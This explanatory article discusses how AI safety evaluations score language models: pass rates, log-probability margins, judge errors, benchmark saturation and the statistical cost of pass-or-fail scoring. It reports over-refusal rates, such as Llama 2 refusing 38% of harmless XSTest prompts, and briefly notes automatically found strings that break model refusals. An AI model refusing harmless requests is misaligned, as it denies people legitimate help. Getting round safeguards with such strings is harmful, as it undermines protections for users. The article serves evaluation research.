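# Log-probability margins and pass rates as indicators in AI safety evaluations

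## How safety evaluations score a model, and what its probabilities add

A safety evaluation of a language model consists of test prompts and a rule for scoring the model's replies. Many of the prompts ask for help with something harmful, and the model passes if it declines or gives a harmless answer. Developers and outside testers usually report the result as a pass rate, the share of prompts for which the model's reply counts as safe.

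A pass rate is based only on the text a model produces. The model also computes probabilities, which a tester can use to work out how likely any given reply was. The log-probability margin is the log probability of a safe reply minus that of an unsafe one, so it measures how much more probable the safe reply was. Two models with the same pass rate can have very different margins, and it is not obvious how much this matters.

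### From a prompt to a probability

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short strings such as a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given a prompt, it computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more likely next token. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. For token $i$ with logit $z_i$,

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

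where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that the person running the model chooses.

Suppose that after a request for bomb-making instructions only two first tokens are plausible: "I", as the start of "I can't help with that", with a logit of 5, and "Sure", with a logit of 3. At temperature 1, "I" has a probability of 88% and "Sure" has 12%. Halving the temperature changes these to 98% and 2%, and doubling it changes them to 73% and 27%. The program running the model picks a token according to these probabilities, or always picks the most probable one at temperature zero. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

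A continuation is any text that could follow the prompt. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) applies this rule to the answer "umbrella", beginning with the softmax probability of the token "um". Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so researchers add natural logarithms instead. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 have log-probabilities of −0.22, −0.69 and −0.11 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. These sum to −1.02, and $e^{-1.02}$ is 0.36, the same as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9. The result applies only to one exact wording. "Umbrella" and "parasol" mean nearly the same thing but have separate probabilities, and so do the many ways of saying no.

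A model's probabilities come from two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained their models on 400 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages and books. A model at this stage only continues text, so it may follow a harmful question with an answer, a refusal or more questions.

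Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant. Two common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of reply people preferred in comparisons, and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges replies against written principles. Refusals seem to come mostly from this stage. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 models with downloadable weights and found that refusal behavior stayed much the same across sizes and generations within a model family. They concluded that post-training shapes this behavior more than architecture does. That conclusion is reasonable but not established, because they had only a few generations per family and the differences between families were not statistically significant.

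### From a reply to a pass rate

HELM Safety, a suite of five benchmarks from Stanford University, scores models in a fairly typical way. One benchmark, SimpleSafetyTests, contains 100 short, plainly harmful requests, such as "How can I make a bomb?" The tester sends each request to the model and stores the response (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, *HELM Safety*, 2024). Two judges, which are other language models given grading instructions, rate how harmless the response is, and the mean of their ratings is the score. Many evaluations reduce the rating to a label. Al Hasan and Biswas had their judges choose between refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance, and for most purposes counted both refusal and safe compliance as safe.

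A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on SimpleSafetyTests but be useless. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. It has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts that differ from them by small edits. For example, a model should explain how to kill a Python process but not how to kill a person. Röttger and colleagues read the responses themselves and marked each as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts.

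XSTest scores have improved a great deal since 2023, but over-refusal persists. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but complied with only 78–84% of harmless borderline prompts. Models in that benchmark that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.84). Al Hasan and Biswas, however, found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and unsafe compliance in their 21 models. One of them, Airavata, refused 41% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of toxic ones. The two studies used different models and prompts, which may fully explain why their results differ. Either way, a pass rate on harmful prompts means little without the compliance rate on harmless ones.

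Judges make mistakes too, and the mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Stanford AIMS's *Application*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, gives the formula. If a share α of responses is truly harmful, the expected measured share is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Take a model that truly fails 1% of items, and a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe replies. The measured failure rate is 1.9%, and more than half of the recorded failures are judging errors.

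Judges also make more errors on some models' replies than on others'. In the experiments of *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a small judge model classed replies from Anthropic's models as engaging with harmful prompts when those replies had steered the user to sources of support. Al Hasan and Biswas's two judges agreed closely about over-refusal but much less about harmful compliance, which is the part a safety score depends on. A margin needs no judge, because the tester decides beforehand which continuation is safe. This is an advantage, although the difficulty then lies in choosing the continuations.

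### When nearly every model passes

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed. They found saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used text benchmarks, more often in the older ones. Safety benchmarks have also become saturated. The HELM Safety scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are taken from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). HarmBench is a larger and harder set of harmful requests.

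| Model (November 2025) | SimpleSafetyTests | XSTest | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Grok-4 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.47 |

The six models score within four points of one another on XSTest. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 are two points apart on SimpleSafetyTests but 51 points apart on HarmBench, so a near-perfect score on an easy test is weak evidence of anything beyond that test. HarmBench, too, now separates models somewhat less well than it did. Stanford AIMS's database of item-by-item results for 81 models lists *HarmBench* as saturated, along with *XSTest*, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team*.

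When a model passes almost every item, small changes in its pass rate are hard to distinguish from chance. If a model passes 99% of 1,000 items, the standard error of its pass rate is about 0.3 percentage points. If a tester treats two runs as independent samples, failures would have to rise from 10 to about 21 before the difference was statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

The usual remedy for a saturated test is a harder one, and it often works. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report that accompanied their release in September 2026, gives a harmless response rate of 99.3% on single prompts about suicide and self-harm. In long conversations where a simulated user steers towards harm, the same model behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases, plus or minus 14 percentage points. Adding the instructions that Anthropic uses in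 its own app raised these figures to 100% and 94%. Anyone who proposes log-probability margins as an answer to saturation therefore has to show that they add something that harder prompts would not.

### Log-probabilities as scores, before the chatbots

Scoring a language model by comparing log-probabilities predates the assistants that most people now use. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, a model's score is the likelihood it assigns to the true reference answers, as a share of the likelihood it assigns to all the reference answers, true and false. No model did significantly better than random guessing, and the largest did worst. A model with 6 billion parameters was 12% less truthful than one of the same family with 125 million. Larger models also did worse when they wrote out their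 answers and people judged them, so the two methods agreed on the trend, at least for those models and questions.

Later that year Askell and colleagues wrote about 200 comparisons, around fifty each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and the rest under "other". Each set a better response against a worse one. They did not compare the plain log-probabilities, since a long response collects more negative terms than a short one. They used

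$$\log\frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)}$$

which measures how much the query $q$ raises the log-probability of the response $a$ over its level without the query. The choice of formula made a significant difference to the results. What they then reported was accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the better response came out ahead. So even here, with graded numbers in hand, the published score was a kind of pass rate.

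The models behind these results were small by present standards, and most had little or no post-training, so their scores don't show how a current assistant behaves. The method became less popular as assistants improved, because a fixed pair of continuations is a poor proxy for what a chatbot will write. Refusals take many forms, as Röttger and colleagues noted, and the forms vary by model. Many developers also don't release log-probabilities. A judge can grade any text from any model, and can do so at large scale. Al Hasan and Biswas collected about 14.3 million judge annotations.

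### Two versions that both pass 99%

Take two versions of the same assistant, A and B, and a test of 1,000 harmful requests at temperature zero. Both versions pass 990 items. For every request the tester also compares the log-probability of a standard refusal with that of a standard compliant opening. On a typical request, version A favours the refusal by 6 nats, which makes the refusal about 400 times as probable as the compliant opening. Version B favours it by 2 nats, or about 7 times. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

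At temperature zero the difference doesn't show, because the model always produces the more probable opening, whether the margin is 6 nats or 2. If the tester sampled at temperature 1 and these two openings were the only options, version A would comply with a typical request about once in 400 tries, and version B about once in 8.

Models with similar pass rates sometimes differ in how well they withstand attacks. Kaiyom and colleagues scored GPT-4o mini at 0.849 on HarmBench and GPT-4o at 0.829. When they added to the prompts strings of characters that an automatic search had found to break refusals, the scores fell to 0.765 and 0.622, widening the gap from two points to fourteen. They did not measure margins, so it is unclear whether margins would have revealed this difference in robustness. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) makes a related criticism of over-refusal benchmarks,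 which count how often a model refuses but don't test whether a small rewording with the same meaning would change the answer.

One question is whether the difference between versions A and B matters, meaning that B does more harm than A once people rephrase requests, argue and attack. If such pressure lowered every margin by 3 nats, A would still refuse a typical request and B would comply. This suggests that B would do more harm, but only if the same pressure lowers both versions' margins by the same amount, which needs evidence.

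Margins might also give testers early warning of a change in the pass rate. If B is A's successor, the typical margin has dropped from 6 nats to 2 while the pass rate has not changed. The pass rate may fall next, or margins may drift between versions for reasons unrelated to safety.

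## What a log-probability margin measures

For a prompt $x$ with a safe continuation $y_s$ and an unsafe one $y_u$, the margin is

$$M(x) = \log P(y_s \mid x) - \log P(y_u \mid x)$$

The margin is the logarithm of a probability ratio, so $e^{M(x)}$ is how many times more probable the safe continuation is than the unsafe one. The model passes an item if $M(x)$ is above zero and fails it otherwise. The share of items passed is a pass rate, but it depends on which of two fixed texts is more probable, not on what the model writes.

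Tang, Pitis and McIlraith (2026), in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, use a request that makes a convenient example: a user asks an assistant to confirm the last four digits of a client's Social Security number. Suppose the client's file is in the prompt and each continuation has three tokens, with these invented probabilities:

| Continuation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Product | Sum of logs |
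|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't say" | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.225 | −1.49 |
| "They are 4829" | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.025 | −3.69 |

The margin is −1.49 − (−3.69) = 2.20 nats, and $e^{2.2}$ is about 9, so the odds are nine to one in favour of the refusal. If these were the only two possible replies, the refusal's share would be $1/(1+e^{-M})$, or 90%. Other margins convert in the same way:

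| Margin (nats) | Odds, safe to unsafe | Safe share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 0 | even | 50% |
| 0.7 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2.2 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 4.6 | about 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 6.9 | about 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

These odds compare only the two texts, so the margin doesn't account for any other response. In the example, the two texts have a combined probability of 0.25, so the model would write something else three times in four, perhaps a politer refusal or the same digits in a different sentence.

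### Long continuations and short ones

The formula above gives the whole-sequence margin. This margin has a literal meaning because, as EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* explains, each summed log-probability is the log-probability of sampling exactly that continuation from the prompt. However, long continuations tend to score lower than short ones.

One solution is to make the lengths equal. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), a test of whether models can identify the numerical precision at which they run, offers only answers with the same number of tokens, such as "16-bit". Whole-sequence margins suit tests like that. Refusals and compliant replies rarely match in length, though, and testers often divide by it:

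$$M_{\text{norm}}(x) = \frac{\log P(y_s \mid x)}{|y_s|} - \frac{\log P(y_u \mid x)}{|y_u|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Tang and colleagues use a margin of this kind, which they call the "margin of safety", to find which sentences in a prompt make a disclosure more likely. EleutherAI objects to dividing by the number of tokens because two models that give every text the same probability but tokenize it differently would get different scores. Dividing by the number of bytes or characters avoids this problem.

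Normalising by length can reverse the result. Suppose the refusal has 12 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and the disclosure has four tokens averaging −1.0. The totals are −6 and −4, so the whole-sequence margin is −2 and the disclosure is about seven times as probable as the refusal. The normalised margin is −0.5 − (−1.0) = +0.5. The model therefore fails on the whole-sequence margin but passes on the normalised one.

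The whole-sequence margin is the right one for a tester who wants to know which of the two texts the model would produce more often. The normalised margin measures which text is less surprising per token, and boilerplate can inflate it. Adding eight tokens of stock apology to the refusal, each with a log-probability of −0.05, lowers its total from −6 to −6.4 but raises its average from −0.5 to −0.32. The normalised margin therefore grows, although the refusal has become slightly less probable.

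Real refusals may well have higher log-probabilities simply because they are formulaic. *Safety Instincts* (2025) compares safe refusals and harmful outputs by their average entropy per token, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In four models facing 1,000 attempts to break their safeguards, refusals had lower entropy by 0.365 to 0.684. For text that a model samples itself, the expected log-probability per token is the negative of the entropy. If a tester's fixed continuations followed the same pattern, refusals would gain roughly half a nat per token from being formulaic.

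Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours longer answers. His alternative computes the probability of each answer under an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be. Length normalisation can also favour shorter answers. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, it improved results when the correct answer was the shorter one and worsened them when it was the longer one. The average gain was small or negative. No single correction seems to suit every test.

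In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six small Norwegian models in two defensible ways and got largely opposite rankings (rank correlation −0.6). The two set-ups differed in five respects, including length normalisation, so the disagreement can't be attributed to length normalisation alone. The tests also measured ability, not safety. Still, knowing only that a ranking "uses log-probabilities" isn't enough to trust it.

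### Answer labels and opening words

In a forced choice the tester puts both replies into the prompt, labels them A and B, and asks the model to pick. If A is the safe one, the margin is

$$M_{\text{label}}(x) = \log P(\text{A} \mid x) - \log P(\text{B} \mid x)$$

This reduces replies of any length to one token each, which makes it useful for comparing long answers. However, the margin then reflects a judgment between two displayed texts, and a model might label the refusal as the better reply yet rarely write it.

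Models can also favour a label regardless of what it stands for. In *QFrBLiMa*, Chaoui and Khoury (2026) asked eight language models which of two sentences was Quebec French, showing each pair in both orders. Three of the models, Mistral NeMo, Qwen3 8B and Aya Expanse, chose A in 82–92% of their judgments in either order, although A was correct only half the time. The study recorded the models' written answers, not label probabilities, but a preference this strong would presumably show in a margin too.

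Suppose the margin would be $m$ without any bias and the model adds $b$ nats in favour of A. The margin is then $m+b$ when the safe reply is A and $m-b$ when it is B. If $m$ is 1 and $b$ is 3, the model passes in one order with a margin of 4 and fails in the other with a margin of −2. This fits the results for the three models, which were right in exactly one order for 79–84% of pairs. Averaging the two margins gives $m$, as long as the bias is the same in both orders.

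A cheaper variant looks only at how a reply begins. *GradShield* (2026), a method for keeping a model safe while someone trains it further, uses

$$S(x) = z_{\text{I}} - z_{\text{Sure}}$$

where $z$ is the logit of each word as the first token of the response. This is a margin as well. All tokens share the same denominator in the softmax function, so at temperature 1 a difference of logits equals a difference of log-probabilities. The score takes a single pass through the model, and a training procedure can adjust the model to raise it, which is not possible with a judge's verdict.

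The weakness is that "I" can also begin a compliant reply, such as "I can help with that". *GradShield* partly tests for this by training on harmful responses that open with "I can help" instead of "Sure", and finds that the logit of "Sure" still rises significantly. This is good evidence for the "Sure" half of the score, but such training would presumably raise the logit of "I" too, and the two changes would partly cancel.

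### Adding up the ways to refuse

A model that words its refusals in many different ways can get a misleadingly low margin. Suppose a model's first token is "I" with probability 0.55 and "Sure" with probability 0.45, and every reply starting with "I" is a refusal. At temperature zero, this model refuses. Suppose also that its refusals vary, so the tester's chosen refusal has a probability of only 0.2 after "I", while the chosen compliant reply has a probability of 0.9 after "Sure". The two texts have probabilities of 0.11 and 0.405, so the margin is −1.3 and the model fails the item.

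To avoid this, a tester can add up the probabilities of a set $A$ of safe continuations and a set $U$ of unsafe ones:

$$M_{\text{set}}(x) = \log \sum_{y \in A} P(y \mid x) - \log \sum_{y \in U} P(y \mid x)$$

With all the refusals in one set and all the compliant replies in the other, the margin in the example is log(0.55/0.45), or +0.2. The probabilities in each set should be summed before taking the logarithm, because averaging the log-probabilities would let one rare phrasing pull the score far down. For two refusals with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.0004, the sum is about 0.4, but the average of the logs corresponds to a probability of 0.013.

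*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) applied the formula to moral judgments. One set contained "Acceptable" and "Yes" and the other contained "Unacceptable" and "No", each with and without a capital letter. The logarithm was useful because the probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1 in 59% of the examples, and at probabilities that low, a large change in the odds barely changes the probability.

Open-ended refusals are harder to list than short answers like these. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds up the probability of standard refusals in several languages and gets a total of only 1.05–1.15%. The paper acknowledges that this measure misses refusals in an unexpected language, such as French in place of Twi. It relies mainly on the average log-probability per token of stock phrases like "I'm sorry". That is only half of a margin, because it isn't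 compared with the log-probability of an unsafe continuation, so it can fall just because the model has become less sure of its wording.

The margin also depends on the wording of the prompt, and testers can average over different wordings. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) puts each dilemma to a model in three equivalent forms, with two orders of the options and ten repeats, and uses the share of the 60 answers that break a moral rule. The paper samples answers, but testers can apply the same design to margins by computing $M$ for each version of the prompt and reporting the mean.

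At the extreme, the two sets could together contain everything the model might do. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) comes close to this for agents, which are models that act through software tools. It searches over possible runs of an agent and calculates the share $S$ of their probability held by the safe ones. The logarithm of $S/(1-S)$ would then be a margin over all the runs in the search. However, this method needs something to judge whether each run is safe, and one advantage of the margin was that it didn't need a judge.

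### Agreement and average margin

A set of margins can be summarised by counting signs or by averaging sizes. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, defines the two summaries as separate quantities. Start with a population of pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, and a rule $S$ that scores a response under the model. Then

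$$A = \Pr\left[S(x,y^+) > S(x,y^-)\right], \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}\left[S(x,y^+) - S(x,y^-)\right]$$

The agreement $A$ is the chance that the model ranks a random pair correctly, and $\mu$ is the mean margin. Both depend on the pairs and the scoring rule as well as the model. Li tested eight Qwen2.5 models on 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a public collection of preferred and rejected responses, using log-probability per token as the score. Agreement tended to be high on pairs about code and lower on adversarial, refusal and safety-related pairs. A model could therefore have high overall agreement but low agreement on the pairs that a safety tester cares about.

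An example from Tang and colleagues shows why the rule needs stating. They reported that the margin of safety rose by 14.41 after they removed a sentence conveying urgency from their privacy prompt and added protective ones. Their formula averages over tokens, so this rise would mean that the per-token odds increased by a factor of about 1.8 million. That is suspiciously large for ordinary sentences, and the number may be a whole-sequence difference instead.

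Li also works out how many pairs a tester needs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its true value, gives for agreement

$$K \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerable error and $1-\delta$ the confidence. An error of 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 pairs, and an error of 0.02 takes 4,612. For the mean margin the requirement grows with the square of the range. If every margin lies between $a$ and $b$,

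$$K \ge \frac{(b-a)^2}{2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

With a range of 2 nats and an error of 0.1, the required sample size is again 738. With a range of 20 nats, which is easy to reach when the scores are whole-sequence sums, the same error requires about 74,000 samples. Allowing an error of 1 nat reduces that to 738.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. With all 5,120 pairs, the bound puts the error in agreement at 0.019, while resampling Li's data gave about 0.012. The bounds assume independent pairs and don't account for wrong labels or a badly chosen test. The second bound needs a known range, which log-probabilities do not have, so Li used resampling for the mean margin.

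The missing range matters because margins can have heavy tails, so one rare token or very improbable sequence can dominate an average. If 99 of 100 pairs have a margin of +2 and one, with a long and oddly formatted refusal, has −200, the model ranks 99% of pairs correctly but its mean margin is −0.02. Clipping every margin to between −10 and 10 raises the mean to 1.88 and supplies the range that the bound requires. But the tester chose the limit of 10, and the clipped item might have been a real and serious failure. Li suggests clipping, robust averages or reporting the full distribution. Reporting the full distribution seems best for safety work, where the worst items are usually the ones of interest.

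### Whether a likely reply is a preferred one

Describing a margin of 2.2 nats as a fairly strong preference for refusing assumes that a model gives more probability to replies it approves of. It also assumes that a reply's content matters more than how common or formulaic it is, and that a wider gap means a stronger preference.

For a model fresh from pretraining, the assumption about approval is weak, since a popular falsehood can be more probable than an unpopular truth. Post-training makes the assumption more plausible, because it raises the probability of replies that people rewarded. How much more plausible is easiest to see with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. As Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, the trained model has an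 implicit reward for each reply:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + b(x)$$

$P_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a fixed reference model, usually the one from which training began, $\beta$ is a constant, and $b(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the reward of the unsafe reply from that of the safe one removes $b(x)$ and leaves

$$\beta\left[M(x) - M_{\text{ref}}(x)\right]$$

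The learned preference corresponds to the change in the margin, not the margin itself. If the margin in favour of the refusal is 3 nats under the reference model and 4 nats under the trained model, only 1 nat comes from this training.

A more general problem is that the margin also reflects how familiar each reply is. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that the probability of a sentence depends mainly on how likely its message is. To isolate grammar, linguists therefore compare minimal pairs, which are sentences with the same message that differ in one grammatical detail. Safety testers can't hold the message constant, because a refusal and a compliant reply must differ in message. The nearest equivalent is a pair that is otherwise alike, such as "I will tell you" and "I won't tell you", but most test pairs are much less alike than that.

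*Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (Cho, So and Lee, 2025) measured how much of a model's choice does not depend on the question. The study scored each answer twice, once normally and once with the question blank, and compared the gap between the top two answers in the blank condition with the further gap that the question added. The blank-condition gap was larger in 20–40% of cases when the prompt listed the options and in 50–60% when it did not. Dividing by length did not help and sometimes made the problem worse. The tests covered knowledge and common sense, but the same check applies to safety evaluations. If a stock refusal leads by 5 nats after a request for a bomb recipe and by 4 after no request at all, the request accounts for only 1 nat. Subtracting the blank-prompt score, as Askell and colleagues did in 2021, removes the other 4.

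Formatting alone can change the size of a margin. When Li repeated the experiment with prompts in Qwen's chat format instead of plain text, the mean margin of the 7-billion-parameter assistant model rose from 0.35 to 0.69, while its agreement rose only from 77.1% to 77.8%. It seems implausible that the model's preferences had doubled in strength. In the 3-billion-parameter version, the margin also nearly doubled, but agreement rose by about five percentage points. Li argues that likelihood measures how well a response fits the model's distribution, and that a likelier response is not necessarily safer or more useful.

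Even a genuine preference would not fix the size of the gap. In the choice model that Khorasani and colleagues use, the log-odds of choosing one reply over another are

$$\frac{r_1 - r_2}{q}$$

where $r_1 - r_2$ is the difference in value and $q$ is the amount of noise in the choice. Doubling both leaves every choice probability the same. A margin of 2 nats could come from a mild preference that the model follows consistently or from a strong one that it follows erratically, and rescaling all of a model's logits has the same effect as changing $q$. Comparing two models' margins as strengths of preference means assuming that they are equally noisy.

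### When strength and direction come apart

Chaoui and Khoury's study of Quebec French also includes a case where bigger margins went with worse performance. Besides the eight language models, they trained five smaller text classifiers to score how Québécois a sentence was from 0 to 1. They then compared the scores for 1,205 pairs of sentences that differed in one regional expression, such as *casse-tête*, the Quebec word for a jigsaw, and *puzzle*, the word used in France. CamemBERT ranked the most pairs correctly (72.45%) and had the smallest median absolute margin (0.043). BERT-base-cased ranked the fewest correctly and had the largest median absolute margin (0.098). It also most often gave the wrong sentence a much higher score.

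This result is a reason for caution but does not establish a general rule, because the study tested only five classifiers and these margins are differences between classifier scores, not log-probabilities. Within a single model, stronger preferences can still be more reliable. The language models in the study could label a preference as strong or slight, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was right in 97.0% of its strong preferences and 90.5% of its slight ones. A tester might therefore be justified in using margins to find the items on which one model is least reliable, but not in ranking two models by their average margins.

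In *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied phrases such as "men and women", where both orders are grammatical but one is more common. For 75 phrases in each of eight languages, they counted both orders in large collections of web text. These counts gave them an outside measure of how large each margin ought to be, which safety testers lack. They then took the whole-sequence margin between the two orders in six models and converted it to a probability using the formula in the table above.

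On average across languages, the models favoured the more usual order for 73–79% of phrases, and their probabilities were off by 0.19 to 0.24. For an order that writers use 75% of the time, a typical model might therefore give 55% or 95%. Accuracy and average error are on different scales, so it is hard to say exactly how much better the models were at predicting the direction of a preference than its strength. They did well on both in Chinese, partly because Chinese usage is nearly always one-sided, so a confident model that gets the direction right is bound to be close. In Indonesian and Turkish, the models got the direction right for many phrases but gave probabilities far from actual usage.

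No collection of text can show how much more probable a refusal should be than a bomb recipe. Tang and colleagues propose that developers strengthen a prompt until its margin reaches a target, but leave setting that target to future work.

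## What is lost when a margin is cut to pass or fail

A pass rate computed from margins keeps the sign of each margin and discards its size, so a refusal that leads by 0.1 nats counts the same as one that leads by 10. Medical statisticians call this dichotomisation, and many dislike it. Erik van Zwet (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, describes a study of 21,435 clinical trials he did with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell. On average, the two thirds of trials with a yes-or-no outcome had more participants than those with a numerical outcome, yet they had larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results.

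The trials tested different treatments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the loss from dichotomising. A short calculation gives that loss exactly for an idealised set of margins.

### The cost in test items

Suppose a model's margins follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. An item passes if its margin is above zero, so the expected pass rate is

$$p = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

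where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. A pass rate of 99% corresponds to a $z$ of 2.33, which means that the average margin is 2.33 standard deviations above zero.

Now let the mean fall by a small amount, $\delta$ standard deviations, while the spread stays the same. With $n$ items, the standard error of the mean margin is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the fall amounts to $\delta\sqrt{n}$ standard errors. The pass rate falls by about $\varphi(z)\,\delta$, where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the normal curve at $z$, because only items that were just above zero change sign. The standard error of the pass rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so its fall amounts to

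$$\frac{\varphi(z)\,\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

standard errors. The number of items needed to detect a change depends on the square of this signal. The efficiency of the pass rate relative to the mean margin is therefore

$$E = \frac{\varphi(z)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

and a tester who uses the pass rate needs $1/E$ times as many items.

| Pass rate | $z$ | Efficiency | Items needed, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
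| 50% | 0 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 34% | 2.9 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 22% | 4.5 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 7.2% | 14 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 1.1% | 88 |

At a pass rate of 50%, many items have margins close to zero, so a small shift changes the sign of many of them. At 99%, the curve of margins is only a fifteenth as high at zero, so the same shift changes the pass rate by a fifteenth as much. The standard error of the pass rate falls only to a fifth, so the shift is harder to detect. Thresholding therefore loses little information on a test of middling difficulty but much more on a saturated one, and many safety tests are now saturated.

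Version A, the invented assistant discussed earlier, has a typical margin of 6 nats and a pass rate of 99%. If its margins are normally distributed, their standard deviation is 2.58 nats. A successor with the same spread but a mean of 5.23 nats, 0.3 standard deviations lower, would have a pass rate of 97.9%. A tester who gives each version 500 items would expect about 5 failures from A and 11 from the successor.

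The pass rate has fallen by 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of 0.8, or about 1.4 standard errors. The mean margin has fallen by 0.3 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.063, or about 4.7 standard errors. At the usual 95% level, the tester would detect the change about 30% of the time from the pass rate and more than 99% of the time from the mean margin. The pass rate would need about 5,400 items per version to do as well, which is 11 times as many. The formula's figure of 14 applies to very small shifts, and the ratio is lower here because the pass rate becomes more informative as it falls.

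With so few failures, even the standard error of a pass rate is doubtful. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that error bars based on the central limit theorem, the usual justification for treating an average as normally distributed, are far too narrow for small benchmarks. In the extreme case, where a model passes all 100 items, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, although a model with a true failure rate of 3% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

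Both measures become more precise if the tester gives the two versions the same items and analyses the difference on each item. If the versions' margins have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference in mean margins, raising that difference from 4.7 to 6.7 standard errors. With the same correlation and normally distributed margins, the variance of the difference in pass rates falls by only about an eighth, because the two versions seldom fail the same items.

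A developer's decision about whether to release a model is binary, but the data used to make it don't have to be. A commenter on van Zwet's post compares this to a track coach, who either selects a runner or doesn't but still times runners with an ordinary stopwatch.

### When the mean moves and the failures do not

The calculation assumed that the tester wants to know whether the mean margin has moved. Testers more often want to know the model's failure rate, and estimating it from margins requires their spread as well as their mean.

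*Dichotomisation using a distributional approach when the outcome is skewed* describes how medical researchers handle this. To estimate the share of babies born under 2,500 grams, they can calculate it from the mean and standard deviation of all the birthweights instead of counting the babies below the line. Applied to margins, the method estimates $z$ as the sample mean divided by the sample standard deviation, and the failure rate as $1-\Phi(z)$. If the margins are normal, the variance of the estimated $z$ is approximately

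$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{z^2}{2}\right)$$

The 1 in the bracket comes from uncertainty about the mean, and the $z^2/2$ from uncertainty about the spread. At a pass rate of 99%, the bracket equals 3.7, which reduces the gain over simple counting from a factor of 14 to 3.8. At 99.9%, the gain drops from 88 to 15. These gains are still large, but they depend on the normal curve being right far out in the tail, where a tester has almost no data to check it.

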